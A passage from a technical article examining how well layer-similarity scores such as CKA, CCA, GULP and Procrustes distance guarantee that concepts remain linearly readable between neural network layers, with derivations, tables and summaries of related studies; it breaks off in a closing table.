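With two components holding 98 per cent of the variance, $R$ can be at most about 2.1. The remaining directions share 2 per cent, so replacing all of them with noise would lower CKA by at most $2.1 \cdot 0.02^2$, or 0.0008. The language of the text could no longer be decoded from the layer, but CKA would still be above 0.999. Mean CCA would fall sharply if all those directions changed, but erasing the language requires removing at most nine directions, because the differences among ten class means span no more than that. Losing nine of 4,096 directions lowers mean CCA by 0.002.

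Not every model has such layers. In XGLM-4.5B, another multilingual model, 1,702 components were needed to account for 98 per cent of the variance. The risk is greatest where a few components account for nearly all the variance, as can happen with massive activations.

Accurate probes show that information is present, but the model may not use it. A small experiment by Lampinen and colleagues avoids this problem because the network had to report both features. The network received 32 binary inputs; the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned to report both without error on new data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one about 5 per cent.

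If each feature lies along one direction of that layer, the easy feature counts about 100 times as much as the hard one in CKA, whatever the participation ratio. The hard feature cannot be noise, because the output layer decodes it from these activations with perfect accuracy. Whole networks were also compared using representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA that compares tables of distances between inputs. By this measure, a network trained on both features was very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

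If separately trained networks disagree on a component, that is also weak evidence that the component is noise. Lampinen and colleagues note that networks can compute the same difficult feature in several ways that no linear map converts into one another. So two networks may both rely on a weak component and still fail to match on it. Comparing separate networks is even less relevant to neighbouring layers of one network, because the later layer receives the earlier layer's actual activations, including any quirks of training.

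*From Stories to Features* (2026) found that activations vary more along its concept vectors than along random directions, so concept directions are not usually among the very weakest. The paper also measured how the feed-forward part of a layer responds to a small change along a direction. A negative gain means that it shrinks the change. In the model's tenth block, the gain was about −0.08 for the strongest components, −0.19 for a typical concept vector and −0.34 for a typical random direction. If this pattern is general, layers are most likely to weaken the directions that CKA weights least.

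People who monitor a concept choose their direction because a probe or a difference in means has shown that it carries the concept. Its low variance is then no reason to think it unimportant, even though a weak direction chosen at random may well be mostly noise.

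## What does a high score guarantee about reading a concept?

Linear CKA and mean squared CCA both measure how closely linear readouts of two layers agree, averaged over a broad set of targets. This average can be high even if the two layers disagree about one weak concept. But a score near 1 limits how much of a strong concept can disappear. Some other distances between layers also provide guarantees.

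### CKA and CCA as averages over readouts

A target is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, one per input, such as +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's coordinates, $Xw$, with weights chosen to reproduce the target. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams use the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xw - \frac{1}{2}\,w^\top G w.$$

The first term rewards a readout that lines up with the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix $G$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = \frac{1}{n}G^{-1}X^\top z$, so the output of the best readout is

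$$Xw = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{n}\,X G^{-1} X^\top.$$

The other layer's best readout of the same target is $K_Y z$. We measure the agreement between the two readouts by their inner product, $z^\top K_X K_Y z$.

Now let the target be random, with variance 1 on every input and no correlation between inputs, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$. The average agreement is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top K_X K_Y z\big] = \mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y) = \sum_{i,j} (K_X)_{ij}(K_Y)_{ij}.$$

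This has the same form as the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two layers' average agreements with themselves gives a score from 0 to 1.

The penalty determines which score this is. If $G$ is the identity matrix, the penalty is on large weights, $K_X$ is the Gram matrix up to a constant, and the score is linear CKA. If $G$ is the layer's covariance matrix, the penalty is on large outputs and the score is mean squared CCA.

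For a yes-or-no concept, the weights behind CKA are proportional to $X^\top z$, which points along the difference between the class means, so CKA compares difference-in-means readouts. CCA uses the weights of a least-squares probe, so it compares probes instead.

Ridge regression, which penalises both, lies between CCA and CKA. With $G = \Sigma + \tau I$, it multiplies the part of the target along a principal component of variance $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. At $\tau = 0$, every component counts equally, as in CCA. When $\tau$ is very large, the factor is nearly proportional to $\lambda_i$, and *Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) shows that the normalised score approaches CKA.

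The four statements from the first section illustrate the average. The table uses the Gram matrices from that section and four perpendicular targets of unit length:

| Target | Agreement | Correlation between the two readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cities against numbers | 1296 | 1 |
| True against false | 5.76 | 0.6 |
| True cities and false numbers against the other two | 0 | undefined |
| The same value for all four | 0 | undefined |

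The agreements add up to 1301.76, the numerator of CKA calculated in the first section. Two correlations are undefined because at least one layer's readout is zero for every statement.

CKA is 0.992 here even though the two layers' readouts of truth correlate at only 0.6. CKA averages over targets before normalising, so targets that both layers read out strongly dominate the score.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams also consider the best and worst targets of unit length. Their agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

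$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X).$$

In the example these are 1296 and −1.92. The best target is topic. The worst target gives the four statements values in the proportions −1, 3, 1 and −3, and its two readouts correlate at −0.6. So two layers with a CKA of 0.992 can still have negatively correlated readouts for some target. However, the smallest eigenvalue doesn't provide a useful guarantee, because it can't be positive even for identical layers. The activations are centred, so a target with the same value for every input always has an agreement of zero.

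### A concept is one chosen target

The condition $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$ describes random labels. With such labels, a sentence and its close paraphrase are as likely to get opposite values as similar ones, whereas a real concept usually gives both the same label.

A random target is spread evenly over all possible directions in the space of labels, so its readouts mix every component of the layer in proportion to variance. When many components contribute, the correlation between the two readouts is usually close to CKA. A concept may instead lie along a single weak component. Its two readouts then agree only as well as that component matches across the two layers, however similar the layers are otherwise.

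Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams suggest relaxing the assumption by drawing targets that vary smoothly over the inputs. If $K_z = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ describes which inputs tend to get similar target values, the average agreement becomes $\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_z K_Y)$. If every draw is the same concept $z$, this reduces to the fixed-target formula $z^\top K_X K_Y z$, which a later section uses as a measurement. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites the average-readout result but still warns against treating CKA as a direct proxy for linear separability or for performing the same task.

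A score of exactly 1 does guarantee that the readouts of every target correlate perfectly, however weak the concept, because the two Gram matrices are then proportional. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove more generally, without assuming linear readouts, that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they contain the same information about every label that is a function of the input. Two representations that contain the same information about one label can still differ in everything else.

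The order of the layers also matters when comparing them. A layer computes its output from its input, so the output can lose information but can't add any. In a transformer, this doesn't hold for the vectors at a single token position, because attention brings in information from other tokens. A concept can therefore be absent from one layer's vector at the final punctuation mark and present in the next layer's.

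### How much of one concept can disappear?

Real scores are below 1, so the useful question is how much a concept can change at a given score. Let $K$ and $L$ be the centred Gram matrices of the two layers, and let $z$ be the concept's labels, centred and scaled to unit length. Define the concept's normalised strength in the first layer as

$$s_X(z) = \frac{z^\top K z}{\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

and likewise $s_Y(z)$ with $L$. If a fraction $q$ of the inputs has the concept and the class means are a distance $\Delta$ apart, then $z^\top K z = n\,q(1-q)\Delta^2$. This is $n$ times the variance that the concept contributes. Since $\lVert K\rVert_F = \lVert X\rVert_F^2/\sqrt{R}$, the strength is

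$$s_X(z) = p\sqrt{R},$$

where $p$ is the share of the layer's variance due to the gap between the class means, and $R$ is the participation ratio.

Scaling both Gram matrices to unit size gives two unit-length lists of numbers whose cosine is the CKA, so the squared distance between them is $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$. The change in strength is the inner product of their difference with $zz^\top$, which also has unit size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

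$$\lvert s_X(z)-s_Y(z)\rvert \;\le\; \left\lVert \frac{K}{\lVert K\rVert_F}-\frac{L}{\lVert L\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F = \sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}.$$

This holds for every concept, including those nobody has labeled. A concept can vanish completely only if its original strength is no greater than the right-hand side, which means its variance share is at most $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})/R}$.

| CKA | Largest change in strength | Largest share that could vanish, $R=2$ | $R=10$ | $R=25$ | $R=100$ |
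|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.447 | 31.6% | 14.1% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

These limits can barely be improved. At a CKA of 0.99 and $R=25$, the bound gives 2.83 per cent and the deletion formula from the previous section gives 2.82 per cent. The limit in that section for replacing a direction with noise was lower, at 2.0 per cent, because the noise itself reduces the score.

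A high score therefore guarantees that concepts accounting for much of the variation among the inputs are at least partly preserved. With $R=25$ and a CKA of 0.99, a concept with 10 per cent of the variance has a strength of 0.5, of which at least 0.36 must remain. A concept with 1 per cent of the variance has a strength of 0.05 and could disappear. The rare concept in the previous section occurred in 1 per cent of inputs and had 0.04 per cent of the variance, so CKA would have to exceed 0.999998 to rule out its complete loss. A lower CKA could be enough on a dataset where the concept is more common.

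In the four-statement example, truth's strength falls from 0.110 in the earlier layer to 0.040 in the later one. The bound allows a change of up to 0.125, which is more than 0.110, so CKA alone could not have ruled out a complete loss.

The bound concerns the distance between the class means, which need not match a probe's accuracy. The languages in the previous section's multilingual models had little variance but were almost perfectly decodable. Strength implies accuracy only when it is large. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove two such results in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), where the quantity called strength here appears as the alignment between a kernel and the labels. For balanced classes, there is a classifier with

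$$\text{error rate} \le 1 - \frac{s}{\Gamma},$$

where $\Gamma \ge 1$ is larger when some inputs have unusually large Gram entries. The classifier they construct projects activations onto the difference in means. For regression on a target with variance 1, the mean squared error is at most $2(1-s)$.

Guessing gives an error rate of 0.5, and predicting the average for every input gives a squared error of 1. Both bounds are therefore uninformative unless $s$ exceeds one half, which requires the concept to account for at least 10 per cent of the variance when $R=25$. To guarantee that strength in a second layer with a CKA of 0.99, the concept would need to account for about 13 per cent of the variance in the first. Probes often succeed far below these levels, but a high CKA doesn't guarantee that they will.

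A low score also doesn't show that a concept has been lost. Suppose one layer has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a second layer has 100 copies of one of those features and one copy of each of the others. CKA between the two layers is only 0.20, even though every linear readout of the first can also be computed from the second. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function.

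### GULP and the worst regression task

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) designed GULP, a distance between two layers, to cover every linear prediction task at once. They scale each layer to a total variance of 1 and fit a ridge regression from each to the same target. The distance is the largest root-mean-square gap between the two sets of predictions, over all targets whose mean square is at most 1. No labels are needed, because the definition includes every possible labelling.

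With $K_X$ and $K_Y$ now standing for the ridge readout matrices, the gap for a given target depends only on $D = K_X - K_Y$. The worst case is the largest singular value of $D$. To compute the distance, Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

$$d^2 = \mathrm{tr}(K_X^2) + \mathrm{tr}(K_Y^2) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y) = \lVert D\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $D$.

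The two definitions are generally not equal, although the GULP paper states that they are. The definition averages the squared gap over the inputs for a single worst-case target. The proof moves the maximum inside this average, which allows a different worst target for each input and can increase the result but never reduce it. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, because a matrix's largest singular value is never greater than the root of the sum of its squared singular values. The bound equals the worst case only if the layers' readouts differ along a single direction. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur repeat the step when they extend GULP to nonlinear kernels.

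In the four-statement example with $\tau = 0.1$, the true worst-case gap is 0.40 and the formula gives 0.57. If $D$ had 100 equal singular values, the formula would give ten times the true worst case.

The guarantee still holds after the correction. If the formula gives 0.1, then for any concept labelled +1 and −1, the ridge predictions from the two representations differ by at most 0.1 in root mean square. A large value is harder to interpret because it may come from one concept that has changed completely or from small differences on many targets.

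The guarantee's usefulness for a weak concept depends on the penalty $\tau$. If the second layer lacks a component with a share $p$ of the variance, the gap for that component is $p/(p+\tau)$, ignoring the slight rescaling of the other components. For a component with 1 per cent of the variance, the gap is 0.01 at $\tau=1$, 0.5 at $\tau=0.01$ and 0.99 at $\tau=0.0001$. A strong penalty shrinks both layers' predictions of a weak concept close to zero, so they agree whether or not the concept is present.

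A weak penalty also has drawbacks. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared networks trained on handwritten digits using $\tau=10^{-6}$, the distance largely reflected how many independent dimensions each layer had. Their bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/(\tau^3\sqrt{n})$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If $\tau$ is reduced tenfold, keeping the bound the same requires a million times as many inputs, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

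Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers. They assigned a random number to each of 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression to predict these numbers from each model's activations, and compared the predictions on 3,000 other images. Of the distances they tried, GULP with the same penalty as the regressions best predicted which pairs of models would disagree. They conclude that GULP is also meaningful for a single prediction task. But the random labels are drawn from the distribution that the trace formula averages over, so the experiment doesn't measure how well GULP predicts disagreement about a real concept. In another test, GULP failed to predict differences in performance when they replaced linear regression with logistic regression, which many researchers use to train probes.

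### Why Procrustes distance is stricter

Scale both layers to unit total size, and let $P$ be the distance left after the best rotation, so that $P^2 = 2(1-\text{Procrustes similarity})$. With $K$ and $L$ the Gram matrices of the scaled layers, the root-mean-square readout distance in CKA's version of the theorem is $D_{\text{read}} = \lVert K-L\rVert_F$. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that

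$$\frac{P^4}{R_\Delta} \;\le\; D_{\text{read}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2-P^4}{R_\Delta},$$

where $R_\Delta$ is the participation ratio of the difference $K-L$, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It measures how many directions the difference is spread over, and is at least 2.

By the right-hand inequality, a small Procrustes distance forces a small average readout distance. The left-hand one gives $P^2 \le \sqrt{R_\Delta}\,D_{\text{read}}$, which is a tight limit on $P$ only if the difference is concentrated in a few directions. The same 10 per cent of the variance can be lost in two ways:

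| What noise replaces | $R_\Delta$ | Procrustes distance $P$ | Readout distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction with 10% of the variance | 2 | 0.447 | 0.141 |
| 100 directions with 0.1% each | 200 | 0.447 | 0.014 |

The readout distance is ten times smaller in the second case because it depends on squared variances, as CKA does, whereas Procrustes distance depends only on the total variance lost. This explains why Cloos and colleagues, when they optimised both scores, found that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* derives high Procrustes similarity from high CKA, which is compatible with their finding. For a fixed number of dimensions, Procrustes similarity must approach 1 as CKA does, but the more dimensions differ, the closer to 1 CKA has to be to guarantee a given Procrustes similarity.

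Procrustes similarity also gives a guarantee for a single concept. If $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the shares of variance due to the concept in the two layers, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lvert\sqrt{p_X}-\sqrt{p_Y}\rvert \le P.$$

A concept can vanish only if its share is at most $P^2$, which is 2 per cent at a Procrustes similarity of 0.99 and 0.2 per cent at 0.999. This limit doesn't depend on the participation ratio, as the CKA limit does, so it is more useful for layers where a few components hold most of the variance.

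### Equal readouts from differently organised networks

All these guarantees concern what someone could read from a layer, not which neurons carry the information or how the network uses it. A rotation mixes the neurons without changing the Gram matrix, so a score based on that matrix can't distinguish a layer of specialised neurons from a rotated copy in which each neuron responds to many features.

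*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* tests this with small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. The researchers compared 20 ordinary networks with 20 that had an extra training loss, which pushed hidden neurons to specialise in one digit each. To compare how the neurons were organised, they treated each neuron as a point placed according to its responses, then used a Gromov–Wasserstein similarity to compare the shapes of the resulting clouds.

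| Comparison with ordinary networks | Ordinary training | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

In the specialised networks, different digits relied on more separate sets of neurons, and neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. Yet neither CKA nor the Procrustes score differed significantly between the two kinds of network. With an even stronger specialisation loss, CKA fell to 0.936, so it was at least somewhat sensitive to the change.

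The evidence that this reorganisation affected behaviour is weaker. Average accuracy on heavily blurred images was 28 per cent for the specialised networks and 32 per cent for the ordinary ones. This difference was significant overall, but not at any single level of blur. The extra loss also made individual neurons more selective and changed their connections, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. It also compared separately trained networks, not neighbouring layers that share coordinates.

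## Where have layer scores and concept measurements disagreed?

Researchers have found pairs of layers with high similarity scores but different features, and pairs with low scores on which one classifier works equally well. Most of the clearest cases either come from deliberate manipulation or compare different models, and comparisons of different models support claims about neighbouring layers only by analogy. The closest evidence comes from studies that follow individual features from one layer of a model to the next.

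### Features that appear and disappear

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Each feature is inactive on most tokens, and many activate on text about a recognisable subject, such as panic or Estonia.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. Over 10 million tokens, they correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next layer. A feature passed through if its correlation with at least one next-layer feature was at least 0.95, and otherwise disappeared. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, a share that rose to 80 per cent in the later layers. Some features lasted much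 longer, including one for panic and anxiety that had a close counterpart in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

The method compares when features are active, not their directions, so a shared rotation wouldn't by itself make a feature seem to disappear. But the results depend heavily on the threshold. One feature for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a next-layer feature for phone numbers, which is below the threshold, even though the later feature looks like a narrower version of the earlier one.

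The replacement formula from the section on variance shows how such counts can coexist with a high CKA. Suppose that half of a layer's principal components, at every level of variance, keep a correlation of 0.9 with their old values, and the other half don't change. The altered half would all fail the 0.95 test, yet

$$\mathrm{CKA} = 1 - 0.5\,(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.905.$$

If the altered half turned into pure noise, CKA would be 0.5. Gahtan and colleagues measured an average of 0.856 between neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and coordinates as GPT-2 small. So most of the features that disappear are probably weak, or have been altered rather than erased. This argument is rough because features are not principal components and the Pythia score came from passage averages.

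A feature can also drop out of the autoencoder's list while remaining in the layer. To test for this, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's activation that its autoencoder failed to rebuild and projected it onto the missing feature's old direction. They found no sign of the missing features and suggest that these had split or merged with others. But the test assumes that the direction has not turned much. The projection would keep 87 per cent of the feature's strength after a turn of 29 degrees, Oskin's estimate for one layer, but only about 42 per cent after a turn of 65 degrees, Henry's estimate for GPT-2.

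Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one autoencoder on the activations of every layer, which avoided having to match separate lists of features. Neighbouring layers' activation vectors were similar, but for a single token, a feature tended to be active at just one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected a feature to stay active once it switched on, because the residual stream carries information forward. In larger models, neighbouring vectors were more similar and features stayed active over more layers.

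This pattern could arise if concept directions rotate between layers, because a single list of fixed directions can't follow them. Lawson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after using a separate linear map for each layer to convert its activations into the last layer's coordinates. The results were qualitatively the same. However, the maps were trained to predict the model's output, so they may not align every concept. The autoencoder also keeps only the strongest features for each vector (32 in the main experiments), so a weaker feature counts as inactive even if a probe could still read it.

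Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found much more persistence. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, they matched features between layers of the Gemma 2 language model by comparing the autoencoders' parameters, without running any text, and report that features persist over several layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites this work as evidence that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged. The 2024 method pairs the two layers' features one to one, which gives every feature a partner whether or not a close one exists, so the result depends on how good the matches are.

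At the other extreme, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3 per cent of features matched one in the adjacent layer. The paper studied a model of gene activity in single cells, not text. It matched features by direction, so a feature whose direction changed enough between layers would count as lost.

| Study | Model | What counts as the same feature | Result |
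|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Activations correlate at 0.95 or more | More than half appear or disappear per layer |
| Lawson and colleagues | Mainly Pythia models | Same entry in a list shared by all layers | Often active at one layer for a given token |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Closest parameters in a one-to-one matching | Features persist over several layers |
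| *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* | Single-cell model | Similar directions | 2 to 3 per cent match the next layer |

Two autoencoders can learn different features from the same representation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of autoencoders that had the same number of features but differed in how many they could use at once. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 76 per cent of features matched between autoencoders with 512 features, 72 per cent between those with 4,096 and 50 per cent between those with 32,768. If researchers find that half of the features don't match between two layers, they therefore need a similar comparison within one layer before they can attribute the whole difference to the model.

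### One layer, six languages

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five language models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. At each layer of each model, they calculated CKA between the activations for two languages, with one row per problem. They then selected the range of layers with the highest average CKA in each model, 78 layers across the five models, and trained an autoencoder at each layer selected.

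The autoencoder used 128 features per activation vector. Bogdanov and Huang counted how many were active in both languages for the same problem. They then replaced the shared features' values in one language with their values in the other and let the model continue. If the features were interchangeable, the model's next-token prediction should have stayed the same.

| Model | Active features shared | Top prediction changed by the swap |
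|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |

In the layers where Llama's representations of different languages had the highest CKA similarity, the languages shared only five to eight of the 128 active features. In Gemma, the languages shared almost all of them, but swapping the shared features' values often changed the model's prediction. The last column can't be used to rank the models, because a swap alters more than a hundred features in Gemma and only a handful in Llama.

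These numbers are also limited evidence because they come from each model's highest-scoring layers, which may not have scored high in absolute terms. The sample included only the 60 problems that Llama solved in all six languages, and CKA with so few rows is prone to the small-sample bias described earlier. An autoencoder may also split one concept into an English feature and a German one, which would reduce measured sharing even if a single probe worked in both languages.

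A second experiment tested whether raising CKA makes features more interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang trained another set of autoencoders with an added loss that rewarded similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. They left the language models unchanged. CKA between the languages' feature activations rose at nearly every layer. But disruption, measured as the change in next-token probabilities per swapped feature, fell at only 39 of the 78 layers.

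Disruption fell at all 25 Qwen layers but at none of the 16 Gemma layers, even though CKA rose by 0.25 to 0.41 in Gemma. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, up to 0.67, but disruption fell at only 7 of its 17 layers. Results for single layers are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Bogdanov and Huang rescaled the activations before swapping, a different autoencoder came out better at three of the six layers they rechecked, all in Llama or Phi.

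### Different models with similar activations

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and recorded activations at the last token of each question. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether its answer would be correct, and divided the layers at the depth where a probe first did better than chance. Averaged over the 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

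The test for shared information about correctness was to train a probe on one model and apply it to another. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time. Shuffled labels gave 55 per cent, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9 per cent, so the activations added only about three percentage points. This is weak evidence of shared information, although the probe did better than always guessing the more common outcome in 78 of the 91 model pairs.

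They then removed the directions that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. On the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, 1.5 per cent of answers changed, which is about one answer in 70 if all the models took part. On the 224 questions that at least ten models had answered correctly, 5.5 per cent changed, ranging from 3 to 7 per cent across eight models.

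Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode correctness but barely use it. The larger test supports a small effect, but a signal about whether an answer will be right differs from the information needed to work out that answer. Removing the signal could leave answers unchanged even in two models that reason identically. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models use the information that can be read from them than about whether CKA can miss a changed concept.

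Average CKA between two models was high even on questions they answered differently. It was 0.951 on those questions and 0.906 on questions where their answers agreed. Small-sample bias could explain part of this difference if the two groups contain different numbers of questions.

Models with similar inputs and architecture can have high scores even if they haven't learned similar things. In Usama and Chang's baseline, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and another with random labels, and left a third untrained. CKA between the first network and each of the others was high in the early layers, although the networks' filters looked very different and their features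 were not equally useful when tested with linear probes.

### Low scores after a few inputs move

The opposite disagreement is easy to produce by making a concept stronger. In the first section's example, the earlier layer has a topic coordinate of ±3 and a truth coordinate of ±1. Suppose the next layer multiplies the truth coordinate by $a$ and leaves topic alone. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{81 + a^2}{\sqrt{82}\,\sqrt{81 + a^4}}.$$

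| Truth coordinate multiplied by | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Cosine between truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| no limit | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |

The truth direction is the same in both layers, and the rule "true if the second coordinate is positive" still classifies every statement correctly. CKA falls because truth dominates the later layer's Gram matrix but contributes little to the earlier one's.

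Davari and colleagues proved the general result. Take a centred set of activations, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{R},$$

where $m$ is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed, the denominator is the average squared length of all the activations, and $R$ is the participation ratio. The first two factors multiply to the share of the original variance that lies between the moved and unmoved groups. The limit is therefore the same quantity as a concept's normalised strength, $p\sqrt{R}$, in the previous section. If a layer barely distinguished the two groups before the move, CKA ends up close to zero.

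The group can be a single input. With 10,000 inputs, $R=25$ and an outlier whose activation had typical length before it was moved, the limit is about 0.0005. The other 9,999 activations keep their positions relative to one another, and any probe that worked on them still does.

Davari and colleagues altered the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the last layer before the output of a nine-layer image classifier. They fitted a linear classifier to the original activations, then moved one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to about zero, while the same linear classifier remained more than 90 per cent accurate on both sets. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, though the image had to move much further.

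They made these shifts by hand and note that such changes may not occur in many applications, but related effects do arise naturally. Nguyen and colleagues, whom they cite, traced high CKA among the later layers of large image networks to a few dominant images, outliers that raised the score because several layers shared them.

### Irrelevant activity

A layer can also keep everything from the previous one and score low because it adds something else. Suppose the later layer contains an exact copy of the earlier layer's coordinates, plus new ones that are uncorrelated with them. If the new coordinates have $m$ times the old layer's total variance and a participation ratio of $R'$, then

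$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + m^2 R/R'}}.$$

Suppose the earlier layer's activity has an effective dimension of $R = 25$, and the later layer keeps that activity and adds an equal amount of new variance. CKA is 0.95 if the new activity has an effective dimension of 250, 0.71 if it has 25, and 0.20 if it lies along a single direction. A probe that ignores the new coordinates gives the same output in every case. Mean CCA is 1 because each of the earlier layer's dimensions still has a perfect match in the later layer.

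In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted networks to find new ways of solving a task, so they trained a second network with a penalty for resembling the first. They show that if CKA were the penalty, the second network could keep the old solution in part of its activity and push CKA arbitrarily close to zero by filling the rest with activity unrelated to the task. They also show that CCA can avoid this problem. Because of this weakness in CKA, they used a different penalty, so their result shows that the problem can occur but not how often training produces it.

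### Changing the score while holding predictions fixed

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final classification layer explains the difference. But networks with the same outputs can still have very different representations.

Davari and colleagues continued training an image classifier to keep its original outputs while reaching chosen CKA values between its layers. The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. Its accuracy was 85.5 per cent after they maximised CKA between all layers and 85.4 per cent after they minimised it. They also made the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies of 85.5 and 85.7 per cent.

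In the network with maximised CKA, part of one class had moved far from the other images in the last hidden layer. Training produced these outliers through the same mechanism as in the theorem, although the objective didn't specify them. The experiment compares layers of one network, so it applies directly to neighbouring layers, with no need to extrapolate from comparisons between models. However, ordinary training doesn't include a target for CKA, and stable overall accuracy doesn't show that every concept was preserved.

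Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, made smaller changes to a trained network's weights. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be half the average squared difference between the original network's outputs and the altered network's. For a small change $\delta$ to the original weights $\theta_0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_0+\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

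where the Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with an eigenvalue near zero, the weights can move while the outputs barely change. The method takes a step along such directions, corrects any drift in the outputs by gradient descent, and repeats, recalculating $H$ when the approximation becomes poor.

Huang and colleagues applied it to an image transformer with 22 million weights, choosing steps that lowered the highest CKA between any layer of the altered network and any layer of the original. The weights changed by 1.3 per cent in norm, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 per cent. The altered network's highest CKA with the original was lower than an untrained network's.

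The comparison included the last hidden layer, from which a linear classifier computes the class scores. The two networks' outputs nearly matched on the images used, so those scores remained linearly readable from both layers despite the low CKA. Other content seems to have changed, because the images in the altered network's five most similar pairs still resembled each other in subject and colour but were not much more alike in spatial layout than random pairs. The low CKA therefore partly reflects a real change in content that the predictions did not require.

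In small recurrent networks trained to remember three bits, even unsteered random walks along the flat directions changed the activations about as much, measured by CKA, as training from different random weights. Steering the walks to lower CKA changed the activations much more.

### How common is disagreement between neighbouring layers?

The cases have several distinct causes, and the natural ones mostly involve high scores:

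| Cause | Evidence | What was compared | Natural or constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, individual features change | Balcells and colleagues; Lawson and colleagues | Layers of one model | Natural |
| Similar geometry, different active features | Bogdanov and Huang, sharing between languages | One layer, different inputs | Natural |
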